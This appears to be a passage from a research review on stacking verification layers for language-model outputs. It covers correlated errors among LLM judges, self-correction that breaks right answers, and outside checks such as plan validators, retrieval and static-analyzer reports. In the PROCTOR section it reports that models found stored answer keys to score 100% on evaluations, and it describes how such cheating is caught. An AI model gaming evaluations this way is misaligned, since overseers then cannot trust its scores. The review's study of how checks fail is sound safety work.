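Comparing several models' verdicts on the same items gives direct evidence that their errors overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers to decide, for each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The pairs came from a collection in which 100 people had labelled each one, and Kohli took the most common label as correct.

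To measure the overlap, Kohli recorded where each judge was wrong and calculated the correlation between the errors of every two judges. A formula from survey research converts the average correlation, *φ*, into an equivalent number of independent votes:

*effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × φ)*

The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges provided 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. The first five provided 1.96. By the same formula, no number of judges with this average correlation could provide more than about 2.6.

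The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, barely more than the best single judge's 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence. A pipeline that released an answer only after unanimous approval would therefore be much less safe than if the judges' errors were independent.

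The difficulty of the sentence pairs explains only a small part of the gap between 72.0% and 94%. Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed, so the judges may have failed together because some questions had no clear answer. But when Kohli simulated independent judges who found the same items difficult, shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap, or 13.5% when items were grouped more finely by difficulty. On a different task, choosing the better of two responses, the panel was right 92.7% of the time but still had only 1.99 effective votes.

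The study does not establish how far its result applies to checks on longer outputs such as code. Its judges voted, whereas gates act in sequence, but shared errors matter in both cases. An error that all nine judges miss would get past a majority vote, and it would also get past the same judges used as nine gates in a row.

### Whether different checks overlap less

Defenders of added layers can reply that these results mostly concern similar checks, and that developers should combine different ones. Han agrees, and recommends that once errors are highly correlated, developers change the verifier's model family, type of input or source of evidence instead of adding more gates.

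Experiments give some support to checking a model's answers with a model from another family. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured how much more often the answers a verifier accepted were right than the generator's answers overall. Verifiers from another family gave the largest improvement on average, and self-checking gave the smallest. The benefit also shrank as the generator's and verifier's answers became more similar.

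Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept those from other families. Self-checking may also be weak partly because some models already check their work as they write, which leaves fewer errors for a second pass to find. Lu and colleagues found signs of such checking in 96% of the outputs from the Qwen3 models.

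Kohli found that errors were only slightly less correlated between judges from different families than between judges from the same family, with average correlations of 0.39 and about 0.44. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the number of effective votes fell to 1.93.

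The two studies are compatible because Lu and colleagues compared a verifier with the generator it checks, while Kohli compared judges with one another. A verifier from another family may catch more of the generator's errors than the generator itself would. But a third or fourth model, whatever its family, may still add little if most models miss the remaining errors.

The benefit of using a better reviewer can also look like the benefit of using a different one. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by one model, probably Claude Opus 4.6. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement could come from either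 GPT-5.4's greater ability or its difference from the original model.

Song did find that the two reviewers caught partly different errors. Both caught 41.2% of the planted errors that at least one of them caught. But the experiment is small, and the records for the original model's reviews contain no raw output. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than the ones a generator makes.

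Yin (2026) argues in *Grading the Graders* that another language model's verdict is external to the generator but not independent of it, because both models can make the same mistakes. The case for tools and outside evidence is that the result of running a program or taking a physical measurement isn't tied to the generator in this way. Yang's experiment fits this argument. The errors of the fixed rules and the language model judge overlapped about as little as expected if they were independent, while those of two language model judges overlapped heavily.

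A simulation in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* suggests how much combining verifiers with unrelated blind spots could help. Using four such verifiers lowered the blind-spot rate from 76% to 40% and the share of delivered answers that were wrong from 25% to 14%. The researchers built the unrelated blind spots into the simulation, so the results don't show which real verifiers would have them.

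### A measurement that would settle the question

To find out whether a different check reduces the overlap in missed errors, developers could collect many of the generator's wrong answers, establish the correct answers separately, and run every candidate check on all the wrong ones. For each pair of checks, they would count the errors that both miss.

Suppose there are 500 wrong answers and each of two checks misses 100 of them. If the checks were independent, about 20 errors would get past both. If 60 get past both, the second check catches only 40 of the 100 errors that the first misses, although it catches 80% of all errors when used alone. The correlation between the two checks' misses is then 0.5.

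Developers would then compare several pairs: the same model run twice, two models from one family, two from different families, and a model with a tool. The checks in each comparison should have similar miss rates when used alone. Otherwise, a better check could appear more independent, as in Song's experiment. Pairing every generator with every verifier, as *Verification Mirage* does, would help distinguish misconceptions that the two models share from subtle errors and lenient verifiers. The reply would be right if different families, or models paired with tools, missed clearly fewer of the same errors than equally good checks of one kind. Developers would also need to repeat the count on correct answers, because shared false alarms matter too.

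Han's formula can estimate the correlation from only two verdicts on each wrong answer. In a simulation with a true correlation of 0.30, it gave an estimate of 0.274. Finding the ceiling on how many errors added gates can remove takes far more data. Han simulated one verifier that always accepted a tenth of the errors and another that accepted the same errors 97% of the time. Five verdicts per error were too few to tell the two apart, though fifty were enough. The difference matters because adding gates would eventually remove those errors in the second case but never in the first.

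For very rare failures, even a large test may not be enough. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. Dung and Mai give the example of ten independent safety techniques that would all fail together once in ten billion cases, a rate far too low for developers to confirm by counting failures.

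## The case that checks which rewrite outputs break correct ones

Unlike a gate, a revision layer can replace a right answer with a wrong one. The simplest revision layer asks the model to review and improve its own answer. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no help from tools, documents or people, and several studies have found that it breaks more answers than it fixes.

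### Why a review can move a model off a right answer

People usually ask "Are you sure?" when they suspect a mistake, so a layer that sends this question after every answer implies an error even when the answer is right. The question also gives the model no new information, so if its first answer was its best one, a different answer is likely to be worse.

In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked nine models 3,270 yes-or-no questions and followed each answer with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." All nine were less accurate on the second answer. DeepSeek R1 abandoned 7.9% of its right answers, GPT-4o 11.3%, o1-preview 13.2%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 34.0% and Llama 3.1 8B 58.8%.

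The paper also tracked how strongly Llama 3 8B favored the right answer at each stage of its internal processing. The pattern was almost the same after "Are you sure?" as after "You are wrong." Another test removed parts of the conversation to see which part most influenced the final answer. This was most often the request for review when models abandoned a right answer, while the original question had more influence when they kept it. Repeating the question after the request reduced the failures, as these results would suggest.

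### Self-correction without the answer key

Early studies of self-correction reported large gains, including about 15% on a test of commonsense questions. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed that some of these studies had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. The model therefore never revised a right answer and could not break one. Without the answer key, the gains disappeared:

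| Model and test | First answer | Reviewed with answer key | One review, no key | Two reviews, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, commonsense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

With the answer key, GPT-4 improved from 191 to 195 right answers out of 200 on the mathematics problems. Reitich points out that it must have fixed exactly four wrong answers and broken no correct ones. Without the key, GPT-4 had to judge which answers to change.

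GPT-3.5 lost about half its accuracy on the commonsense questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in that test often look relevant, so a request for review can lead the model to switch answers. Llama 2 70B fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on the mathematics problems after two reviews. The researchers tried three wordings of the request on Llama 2 and GPT-4-Turbo, and neither model's reviewed answers were more accurate than its first ones.

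Huang and colleagues also found a second reason for the earlier gains. In one constrained writing task, published scores had risen from 44% to 67% after review, but the review prompt contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. When they wrote a fuller first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8%, and review lowered this to 75.1%. A fair test of a revision layer therefore has to start from the best first prompt developers can write.

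Later work has narrowed the conclusion. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* found no earlier study in which a model successfully corrected its own mistakes on general tasks using only prompted feedback from itself. It identified three exceptions: reliable outside feedback, large-scale training for correction, and tasks that are unusually easy to check, such as those whose answers split into separate parts. Since then, researchers have mostly studied when revision helps and for which models.

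### How accurate a generator can be before revision harms it

A revision pass helps only if it fixes more answers than it breaks. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), express this as a threshold. If *a* is the generator's accuracy, *f* the layer's fix rate and *b* its break rate, then (1 − *a*)*f* must be greater than *ab*. Dividing both sides by *b*(1 − *a*) gives the condition:

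*f / b > a / (1 − a)*

Rewriting fixes more answers than it breaks only if the fix rate divided by the break rate exceeds the ratio of right to wrong answers before rewriting. Reitich independently found the same break-even point.

The layer in the medicines example has a fix rate of 30% and a break rate of 2.5%, a ratio of 12. For the layer to help, the ratio must exceed 4 when the generator is right 80% of the time and 19 when it is right 95% of the time. This layer therefore helps at 80% but does harm at 95%, and it stops helping when accuracy reaches *f*/(*f* + *b*), here 92.3%. Developers could test a layer, find that it works, and later make their product worse by replacing the generator with a better one. Reitich notes that at 95% accuracy, a layer that breaks more than one right answer in 19 does harm even if it fixes every wrong one.

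Some pipelines run the revision step several times. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if the two rates stay constant, accuracy approaches *f*/(*f* + *b*) wherever it starts. For the same layer, the errors per 1,000 answers would be:

| Revision passes | Generator right 80% of the time | Generator right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 50 |
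| 1 | 160 | 59 |
| 2 | 133 | 65 |
| 3 | 115 | 69 |
| 10 | 79 | 76 |

After enough passes, the layer's two rates determine the result, and the better generator's advantage is lost.

The fix and break rates probably vary with the generator. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy fixed 16.7% of its errors, while two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and a version of Claude, fixed 26.8% and 29.1%. At its 16.7% fix rate, the DeepSeek model would benefit from a revision pass only if the pass broke fewer than about 1.1% of its right answers. That fix rate is hard to estimate precisely because the model makes few errors. Break rates can also fall as models improve. In the yes-or-no test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o and o1-preview changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, although both still lost 4.9 points of accuracy. Developers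 therefore need to measure both rates again after each upgrade.

Liu and Meng tested seven models on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of multi-step reasoning questions. Only three did not lose accuracy under repeated revision: o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini stayed level. All three had break rates below 0.5%, unlike the four that lost accuracy, which included GPT-5. So low a rate matters partly because, at 95% accuracy, a model that breaks 0.5% of its right answers needs to fix only 9.5% of its wrong ones to maintain its accuracy, while one that breaks 2% needs to fix 38%.

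Liu and Meng then changed the prompt so that GPT-4o-mini had to verify its answer before revising it. Its break rate fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. A break rate of 2% can lower the score by at most two points in a single pass, so the original loss presumably built up over several passes. The new prompt made little difference to models that already broke very few answers. Liu and Meng conclude that prompts can prevent the damage, but that real gains require a higher fix rate, which probably has to come from training.

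### Repeated checking spares fewer right answers

The verify-first prompt depends on the model recognizing a right answer. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* tests whether models can do this, using eight open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-OSS families with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters. Each model solved mathematics, science and commonsense reasoning problems one step at a time, then checked its answer. If it judged the answer wrong, it looked for the first faulty step and resumed from the point just before it. The cycle repeated until the model accepted an answer, found no faulty step or reached the limit on rounds.

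As the rounds went on, the models flagged a growing share of both wrong and right answers. Selection may explain part of this change, because the right answers that reach later rounds include those the model has already rejected by mistake. Overall, with one check per round, the process broke 10.9% of right answers and fixed 6.2% of wrong ones. By Liu and Meng's condition, a layer with those rates would help only a generator that is right less than about 36% of the time.

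Taking nine verdicts in each round did not solve the problem, as the models still broke right answers at a higher rate than they fixed wrong ones under every voting rule. When any one of the nine verdicts could trigger a revision, the models broke 21.4% of right answers and fixed 8.1% of wrong ones. Requiring all nine to agree lowered both rates, to 6.0% and 3.5%.

It worked better to return the model's first answer in the two situations where most of the damage occurred. These were when the model rejected an answer but could find no faulty step, or when it ran out of rounds, in which case the process broke 77.4% of right answers. When the model accepted its final answer, the process had broken only 2.5% of right answers and fixed 6.4% of wrong ones. This change turned the loss into a gain in nearly every round.

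### Revision under disagreement from other models

Some pipelines show a model the answers of other models, often called peers, and let it reconsider its own. Unlike a bare request for review, a peer's answer adds new information, but it may be wrong. In Huang and colleagues' test of debate, copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticized one another's solutions to school mathematics problems. With nine responses per problem, debate reached 83.0% accuracy. A majority vote among nine separate answers, which doesn't require any model to give up its answer, reached 88.2%.

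*One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) isolates the effect of disagreement. A model answers a multiple-choice question, sees how many peers chose a different option, without any arguments, and answers again. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B correctly said that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. After seeing that three peers chose the reverse, it switched to their answer.

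In one set of 452 revisions by this model, 333 replaced a right answer. The number is high partly because the experiment always had the peers disagree with the model, and a model that is usually right has more right answers that can be replaced. Harmful revisions were about 2.2 times as common when the peers unanimously chose a wrong answer as when they were divided. Hu also cites an earlier experiment by Qu and colleagues, in which a wrong consensus was more likely to overturn a right answer than a right consensus was to correct a wrong one.

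Hu argues that blocking harmful revisions while keeping useful ones is as hard as knowing whether the first answer was right, since a revision that abandons a right answer is harmful by definition. Hu measured how well signals such as a model's stated confidence or internal activity separate its right answers from its wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across six model families, the best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89. A filter based on confidence blocked about 95% of harmful revisions, but it also blocked most of the useful ones.

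When all the models in a group revised their answers after seeing one another's, groups that started mostly right usually ended right, and those that started mostly wrong usually settled on a wrong answer. Increasing the group from 6 models to 24 did not change this. Most of these experiments used small open models and multiple-choice questions, and peers that gave reasons might have a different effect.

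Text added to a prompt can also lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one, even when nobody disputes the answer. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. The revision broke 28 of them, and 100 when the prompt also included helper text written by another model, Mistral. Retrieved documents can have the same effect.

### Tasks on which revision helps

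Other studies have found clear gains from revision. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces CorrectBench, a benchmark that compares 11 correction methods on commonsense questions, mathematics and code. The results vary greatly by task and method. Averaged over several models, Self-Refine raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 18.6% to 40.7%. Reflexion, without its usual tools, lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 18.8 points.

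The GPQA gain may partly reflect poor first answers. GPQA questions normally have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, more than the models scored before revision. Something other than weak reasoning, such as badly formatted answers, may have lowered their first scores.

Tie and colleagues also measured fix and break rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One method they tested was Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes questions that check its answer, answers them and then revises. Combining these rates with the model's first scores shows where the method should help:

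| Test | Accuracy before | Fix rate | Break rate | Fix rate ÷ break rate | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.3% | 31.6% | 8.1% | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| AQUA (mathematics) | 81.3% | 36.0% | 8.0% | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 88.3% | 52.1% | 6.7% | 7.8 | 7.5 |

These figures imply a gain of about 19 points on GPQA but less than half a point on each of the other two tests, even though the fix rate is lowest on GPQA. The method helps on GPQA mainly because the model has many wrong answers to fix and few right ones to break. This may also help explain why the benchmark's reasoning models gained little, since most of them started with high scores.

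How easily a model can check its answer also matters. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and two Gemini Pro models. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding them is hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. After self-correction, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it changed no right answers to wrong ones.

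On a set of multiple-choice reasoning problems, the same model broke about 38% of its right answers and fixed about 20% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy fell only slightly, from 35.0% to 34.5%, because it had nearly twice as many wrong answers as right ones. Averaged across all the models, revision raised scores on every benchmark, but Stav and colleagues had chosen tasks where they expected it to help.

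Recent models also revise their answers while they reason. *AhaPro* (2026) tracks this on Chinese picture puzzles by comparing the first answer a model favors with its final one. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23 of 101 wrong answers and changed 6 of 101 right ones to wrong. At those rates, revision would improve accuracy whenever fewer than about 79% of first answers were right. *AhaPro* found no net gain for Gemini 3.5 Flash after excluding a correction between two closely related phrases.

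### Training and selective revision

A revision layer can help even an accurate generator if it rarely changes right answers. Training is one way to achieve this. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the format of models' training examples and found that the models got better at both keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones.

*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) describes models trained to check their solutions as they produce them. On 500 mathematics problems, the version based on Llama 3.1 70B flagged none of its 385 right answers, so revising the flagged answers could not break any correct ones. But it flagged only 15 of its 115 wrong answers, leaving 100 errors that revision could not fix. The version based on Llama 3.1 8B flagged 135 of its 205 wrong answers, along with 29 of its 295 right ones. A very low break rate can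 therefore come from a check that flags few answers, right or wrong, and so leads to few corrections.

Developers can also restrict revision to the outputs most likely to need it. *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (Li, Wu and Boulet, 2026) describes a system, used with GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, in which the model checks each answer against a stored collection of past errors and corrections and writes a new one only if the answer fails the check. This protects a right answer only if the check recognizes it as right. Replacing one wrong answer with another does no further harm.

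The choice to apply a revision step can also depend on measured rates. Reitich tested a step in which Llama 3.2 solved an arithmetic problem again after seeing Mistral's solution. He used some problems to estimate how often the step fixed wrong answers and broke correct ones, then used those rates to decide whether to apply it to others. The step would have lowered average accuracy from 84.9% to 64.9%, but the rule predicted a loss for every group of problems, so all the answers were left unchanged.

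*Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) tests an automatic checker that examines a model's reasoning as the model writes it and intervenes only when it detects an error. On 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma-4-12B, and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points among the answers that the checker flagged and stayed about the same among the rest.

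## The case for checks that rest on outside evidence

Much of the harm from revision starts when a model rejects its own correct answer. Developers can avoid this by using an outside check, such as a proof checker, a program's tests, a database or a set of fixed rules, instead of a model's judgment. Supporters argue that these checks don't share the generator's misconceptions and give the same verdict every time. They work very well when a program can decide the question by itself. Results are more mixed when a model has to interpret the evidence, because the model may abandon a correct answer for evidence that is wrong or irrelevant.

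### A validator for block-stacking plans

The best-known example is Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks by picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking them. Each action has preconditions. For instance, the planner can pick up a block only if no other block sits on it. A program named VAL checks plans by simulating them. It tests whether each action's preconditions hold and whether the final arrangement meets the goal (*Search, Fail, Recover*, 2026).

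The block-stacking results that Samani and Atkeson cite come from Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati's *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023). For each problem, GPT-4 revised its plan until the checker accepted it or the process reached 15 rounds. When VAL was the checker, it accepted 88 plans, all valid, and 12 problems remained unsolved. When GPT-4 checked its own plans, it accepted 92, but 38 of those, about two in five, were invalid.

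VAL's blind-spot rate and false alarm rate are both zero for plan validity. It accepts no invalid plans, no matter how many the model proposes, whereas a checker that accepts most invalid plans gives the model another chance to get one through with each attempt. VAL also never sends a valid plan back for revision, so the loop can't turn it into an invalid one. Some problems remain unsolved, but developers know exactly which ones.

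Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to three more puzzles. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 had to combine four numbers to make 24. In graph coloring, it had to color the points of a network so that no two connected points matched. Mystery Blocksworld is the original puzzle with its actions and objects renamed to hide their meaning. The table gives the share of 100 problems that GPT-4 solved in each:

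| Puzzle | One answer | GPT-4 checks, then revises | Program checks and reports the first error | Same question repeated until a program accepts | Majority vote of 15 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% | 14% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% | 42% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% | 4% |

In a separate test of its verdicts, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings, which explains why its own checks did so much harm on that puzzle. The fifth column shows the results when GPT-4 gets up to 15 attempts without feedback and the program only determines when to stop. Much of the improvement remained in this setup, while a majority vote over the same number of answers produced almost none. Most of the benefit therefore came from the program's verdict, though the error reports also helped in Blocksworld.

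Newer models can do some of VAL's work themselves. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the rules of Blocksworld and had it check each action's preconditions and work out the resulting state. Critique and revision raised its accuracy from 49.8% to 89.3% without an outside validator. The model in effect followed VAL's procedure, which is possible only when the task has explicit rules. This method also doesn't guarantee a correct plan, and it did not improve the Blocksworld accuracy of a smaller model, Gemma 2 27B.

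### What an exact check can decide

An exact check can be worth having even when a model finds nearly all the errors. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) took 112 human-annotated diagrams, which link the claims and premises in a text, and inserted defects such as a missing field, a duplicate identifier or a circular chain of support. Over three runs, Gemini 3.7 Flash flagged 96% to 100% of the defects of each kind at least once.

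The model did worse on the unaltered diagrams. It flagged 11 of the 112, and its verdict on about 6% of them changed between identical runs. A simple program made no such mistakes and took about a millisecond per diagram, compared with nearly three seconds for the model. In a revision loop, the model would send back about one in ten good diagrams for unnecessary changes.

However, a program checks only what its developers have specified. The generator was supposed to label each argument with a type from a standard list, but the researchers had not given the program that list. In 24 of 112 generated diagrams, the model used a label that wasn't on the list, and neither checker could have detected this. Bąba and Chudziak also note that bugs have led even mature proof checkers to accept invalid proofs.

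Samani and Atkeson similarly point out that in Blocksworld, VAL can establish that a plan is valid, but only running the plan shows whether the robot completes the task. Some tasks have no exact check. *Verbalized Algorithms* (2025) gives the examples of questions about emotion and ethics, for which nobody can write a formal definition of a right answer. Even when a checker exists, developers must be able to translate the problem into the checker's language.

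### Mechanical rejections that a model can't overrule

Many pipelines therefore need both kinds of check, and developers have to decide which one prevails when the results conflict. In the system that Wahi describes, an output must pass the mechanical checks and also get a model's approval, so the model can't override a mechanical rejection.

The PROCTOR system improves the prompts of models that review contracts and code. One model diagnoses failures, a second drafts changes to the prompt, and a third, the Teacher, grades the changes. A grading mistake matters more than a mistake in checking a single answer, because a bad prompt can spoil every answer that follows.

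An early prototype shows why Wahi stopped trusting scores alone. It was meant to improve a prompt for rating code from 1 to 5, but it replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The rating model then wrote prose without any ratings, and the software silently filled in a 3 each time. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the human ratings than the original prompt's scores were, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the broken prompt.

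PROCTOR has five layers of protection:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Isolation | Runs the model under test where it can't find stored answers |
| Separate roles | Gives the three models no tools, and no memory from one round to the next |
| Mechanical checks | Limit the size of each change, scan it for instructions to read files or run commands, and test that the output format still works |
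| Held-out cases | Measure each change on cases that the three models never see |
| Canary cases | Include a test that no honest answer can pass, so that a perfect score reveals cheating |

Isolation matters because models found the answer keys in earlier runs. On one set of 47 contract cases, they scored 100% with file access and 68.1% without it.

A change takes effect only after it passes the mechanical checks and the Teacher approves it. The system then reruns the training cases and undoes the change if fewer of them pass. Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 rounds of changes. Six undid changes that the mechanical checks and the Teacher had both accepted, including one that cut a score from 88.9% to 33.3%. The Teacher missed the damage because it reads the text of a change and can't observe its effects. The total slightly overstates what the system caught, since it includes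 the placeholder prompt, which Wahi says a human auditor caught. It also leaves out any bad changes that nobody noticed, so it can't show how often the system misses them.

Wahi catalogs eleven types of evaluation failure and marks three as having no mechanical remedy. One is misjudging which error matters most. In Wahi's example, a contract clause contained both an illegal 36-month term and a stray semicolon, and the judge failed a model that had flagged the term but not the semicolon. Another is rejecting a sound explanation because its wording differs from the reference. Avoiding either mistake requires understanding what the text means, which fixed rules can't do. In a further type, the judge is lenient toward code that looks tidy but is dangerous. Wahi has only a partial remedy for this and has not measured its effect.

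The mechanical checks also caused failures. The model that drafted changes was allowed to add up to three new examples at a time, but the gate rejected any change with more than one, which caused both rejections for too many examples. A scoring rule also failed correct quotations from contracts because they left out standard wording and so overlapped too little with the reference text.

Errors in the reference data can do more harm. A bug in the software that imported human reviews labelled some faulty clauses as compliant. When a model correctly reported that a contract lacked required tax clauses, the check, though mechanical and consistent, scored this as a mistake, and the system then deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

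### Retrieved passages that replace right answers

VAL turns outside evidence directly into a verdict. Retrieval usually puts the evidence in a model's prompt instead, so the result also depends on how the model uses it. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on questions about well-known people and places. The model received three passages and instructions to answer only from them, or to reply "Not enough information" if they did not contain the answer.

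The model was right in 77.6% of 147 runs with unaltered passages and in 83.7% without any. With the passages, it failed eight questions that it could answer from memory. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers without passages but replied "Not enough information" with them. Overall accuracy fell by less than these eight failures alone would have caused, so the passages probably fixed some other answers.

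Another test suggests that the instruction is the cause. When Fasolino supplied passages that were true but irrelevant, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs, even though it could answer most of the questions correctly. In the runs without passages, the model was instructed to use its own knowledge instead, so the six-point gap combines the effects of the passages and the instruction.

Passages that contain false statements can do more damage. Fasolino altered names, numbers or claims in the retrieved text. Of the answers that had been right with clean passages, 35.7% failed when one passage was altered and 72.0% failed when three were. Many of the new failures were refusals. With three altered passages, the model declined to answer in 62.9% of runs and repeated an altered fact in only 15.2%.

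In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often misleading evidence replaces a right answer. They first asked each model questions without documents and kept only those it answered correctly. They then changed one statement in a supporting passage to support a particular wrong answer, and counted how often the model switched to that answer. This amounts to a break rate for cases where the evidence is misleading.

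One instruction told each model to put the documents first even if they seemed mistaken, and another let the model's own knowledge override them. Across 15 models and three sets of questions, the documents-first instruction raised the average rate of switching to the planted answer by 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points. On one set of trivia questions, GPT-5.6 switched about 20% of the time under the documents-first instruction and 8% under the other. For Llama 3 8B, the rates were about 38% and 26%. The same pattern held for all 15 models on medical exam questions in English and Chinese.

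The stricter instruction had little benefit. With unaltered passages, average accuracy on the trivia questions was almost the same under both instructions. In a separate test of two small models on 500 questions, the stricter instruction produced no clear increase in corrected answers where the model's own belief was wrong.

These rates apply only when a passage is misleading, and the researchers planted the false statements themselves. If 5% of a system's questions bring up a misleading passage and the model follows it 20% of the time, the system would lose about 1% of its right answers this way. To estimate the harm, developers need to know how often their own sources are wrong.

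### Tool reports that models accept too readily

A tool's report can mislead a model in much the same way. Programmers use static analyzers, which examine code without running it, to find security flaws. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied how models use these reports when judging whether a function is safe. They took pairs of C or C++ functions, one with a flaw and one with the flaw repaired, and varied only the analyzer's notes. Some notes were true, while others falsely described a missing safety check as present or an existing one as missing.

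True notes barely helped, raising accuracy by about two points in the two model configurations tested. False assurances did much more harm than false warnings. A DeepSeek chat model detected 75% of the flawed functions when given true notes about the relevant operations and 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. In a further test, false assurances significantly lowered detection by 13 to 19 points for four of seven other models. False warnings never significantly lowered accuracy in any of the 11 configurations tested. They raised the DeepSeek chat model's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it.

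A possible explanation, based on the models' answers, is that a warning prompts a model to inspect the code, while an assurance leads it to stop checking. The DeepSeek chat model disputed 80% of the false warnings but only 28% of the false assurances. It could usually detect a false assurance but often didn't check. When Liu and Gao prompted it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the claims in the false assurances, close to the 79% it refuted in the false warnings.

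Under Wahi's rule, passing a mechanical check never settles the matter, but these models often treated a reassuring report from the tool as if it did.

Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. One wording that presented each assurance as a claim to verify seemed to raise accuracy by 18 points, but on new functions the gain shrank to about 7 points and was no longer statistically significant. Verifying the notes in a separate step and then showing the model which ones the code contradicted worked better. On 300 new pairs, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection rate when the assurances were false from 54% to 66%, without lowering its accuracy when the notes were true. A second model's gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

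Liu and Gao invented the false notes and made sure the code could disprove them. A real analyzer's mistakes may be harder to spot, and models might then defer to them even more often.

### What decides whether evidence helps

Retrieval can also improve answers. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3 8B, on 200 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different articles. The model answered 22% correctly without retrieval and 58% with it. Like Fasolino's model, it was told to answer only from the retrieved passages.

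The two studies differ most in how many questions the model could answer from memory. Fasolino's model could answer 83.7% of them, so retrieval had far more right answers to break than wrong ones to fix. Retrieval can be treated as a layer that revises the answer from memory. By the break-even condition for revision layers, it would have to fix Fasolino's wrong answers at more than 5.1 times the rate at which it broke right ones. For Jain and Vedam's questions, a ratio above 0.28 would be enough.

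The passages must also contain the answer. When Jain and Vedam removed the most important passage, accuracy fell from 58.5% to 28.5%. It fell to 27.0% when they replaced that passage with one that did not support the answer. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by about 20 points in both cases. For 7 of 51 questions, the small model still answered correctly when they removed either of two supporting passages, but failed when they removed both. Testing one passage at a time would have missed this.

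What the model may do when the evidence is missing decides much of the rest. The possible results are:

| Retrieved passages | Model would be right without them | Model would be wrong without them |
|---|---|---|
| Support the right answer | Usually stays right | Can be fixed |
| Are irrelevant | Becomes a refusal if the model may use only the passages | Stays wrong or becomes a refusal |
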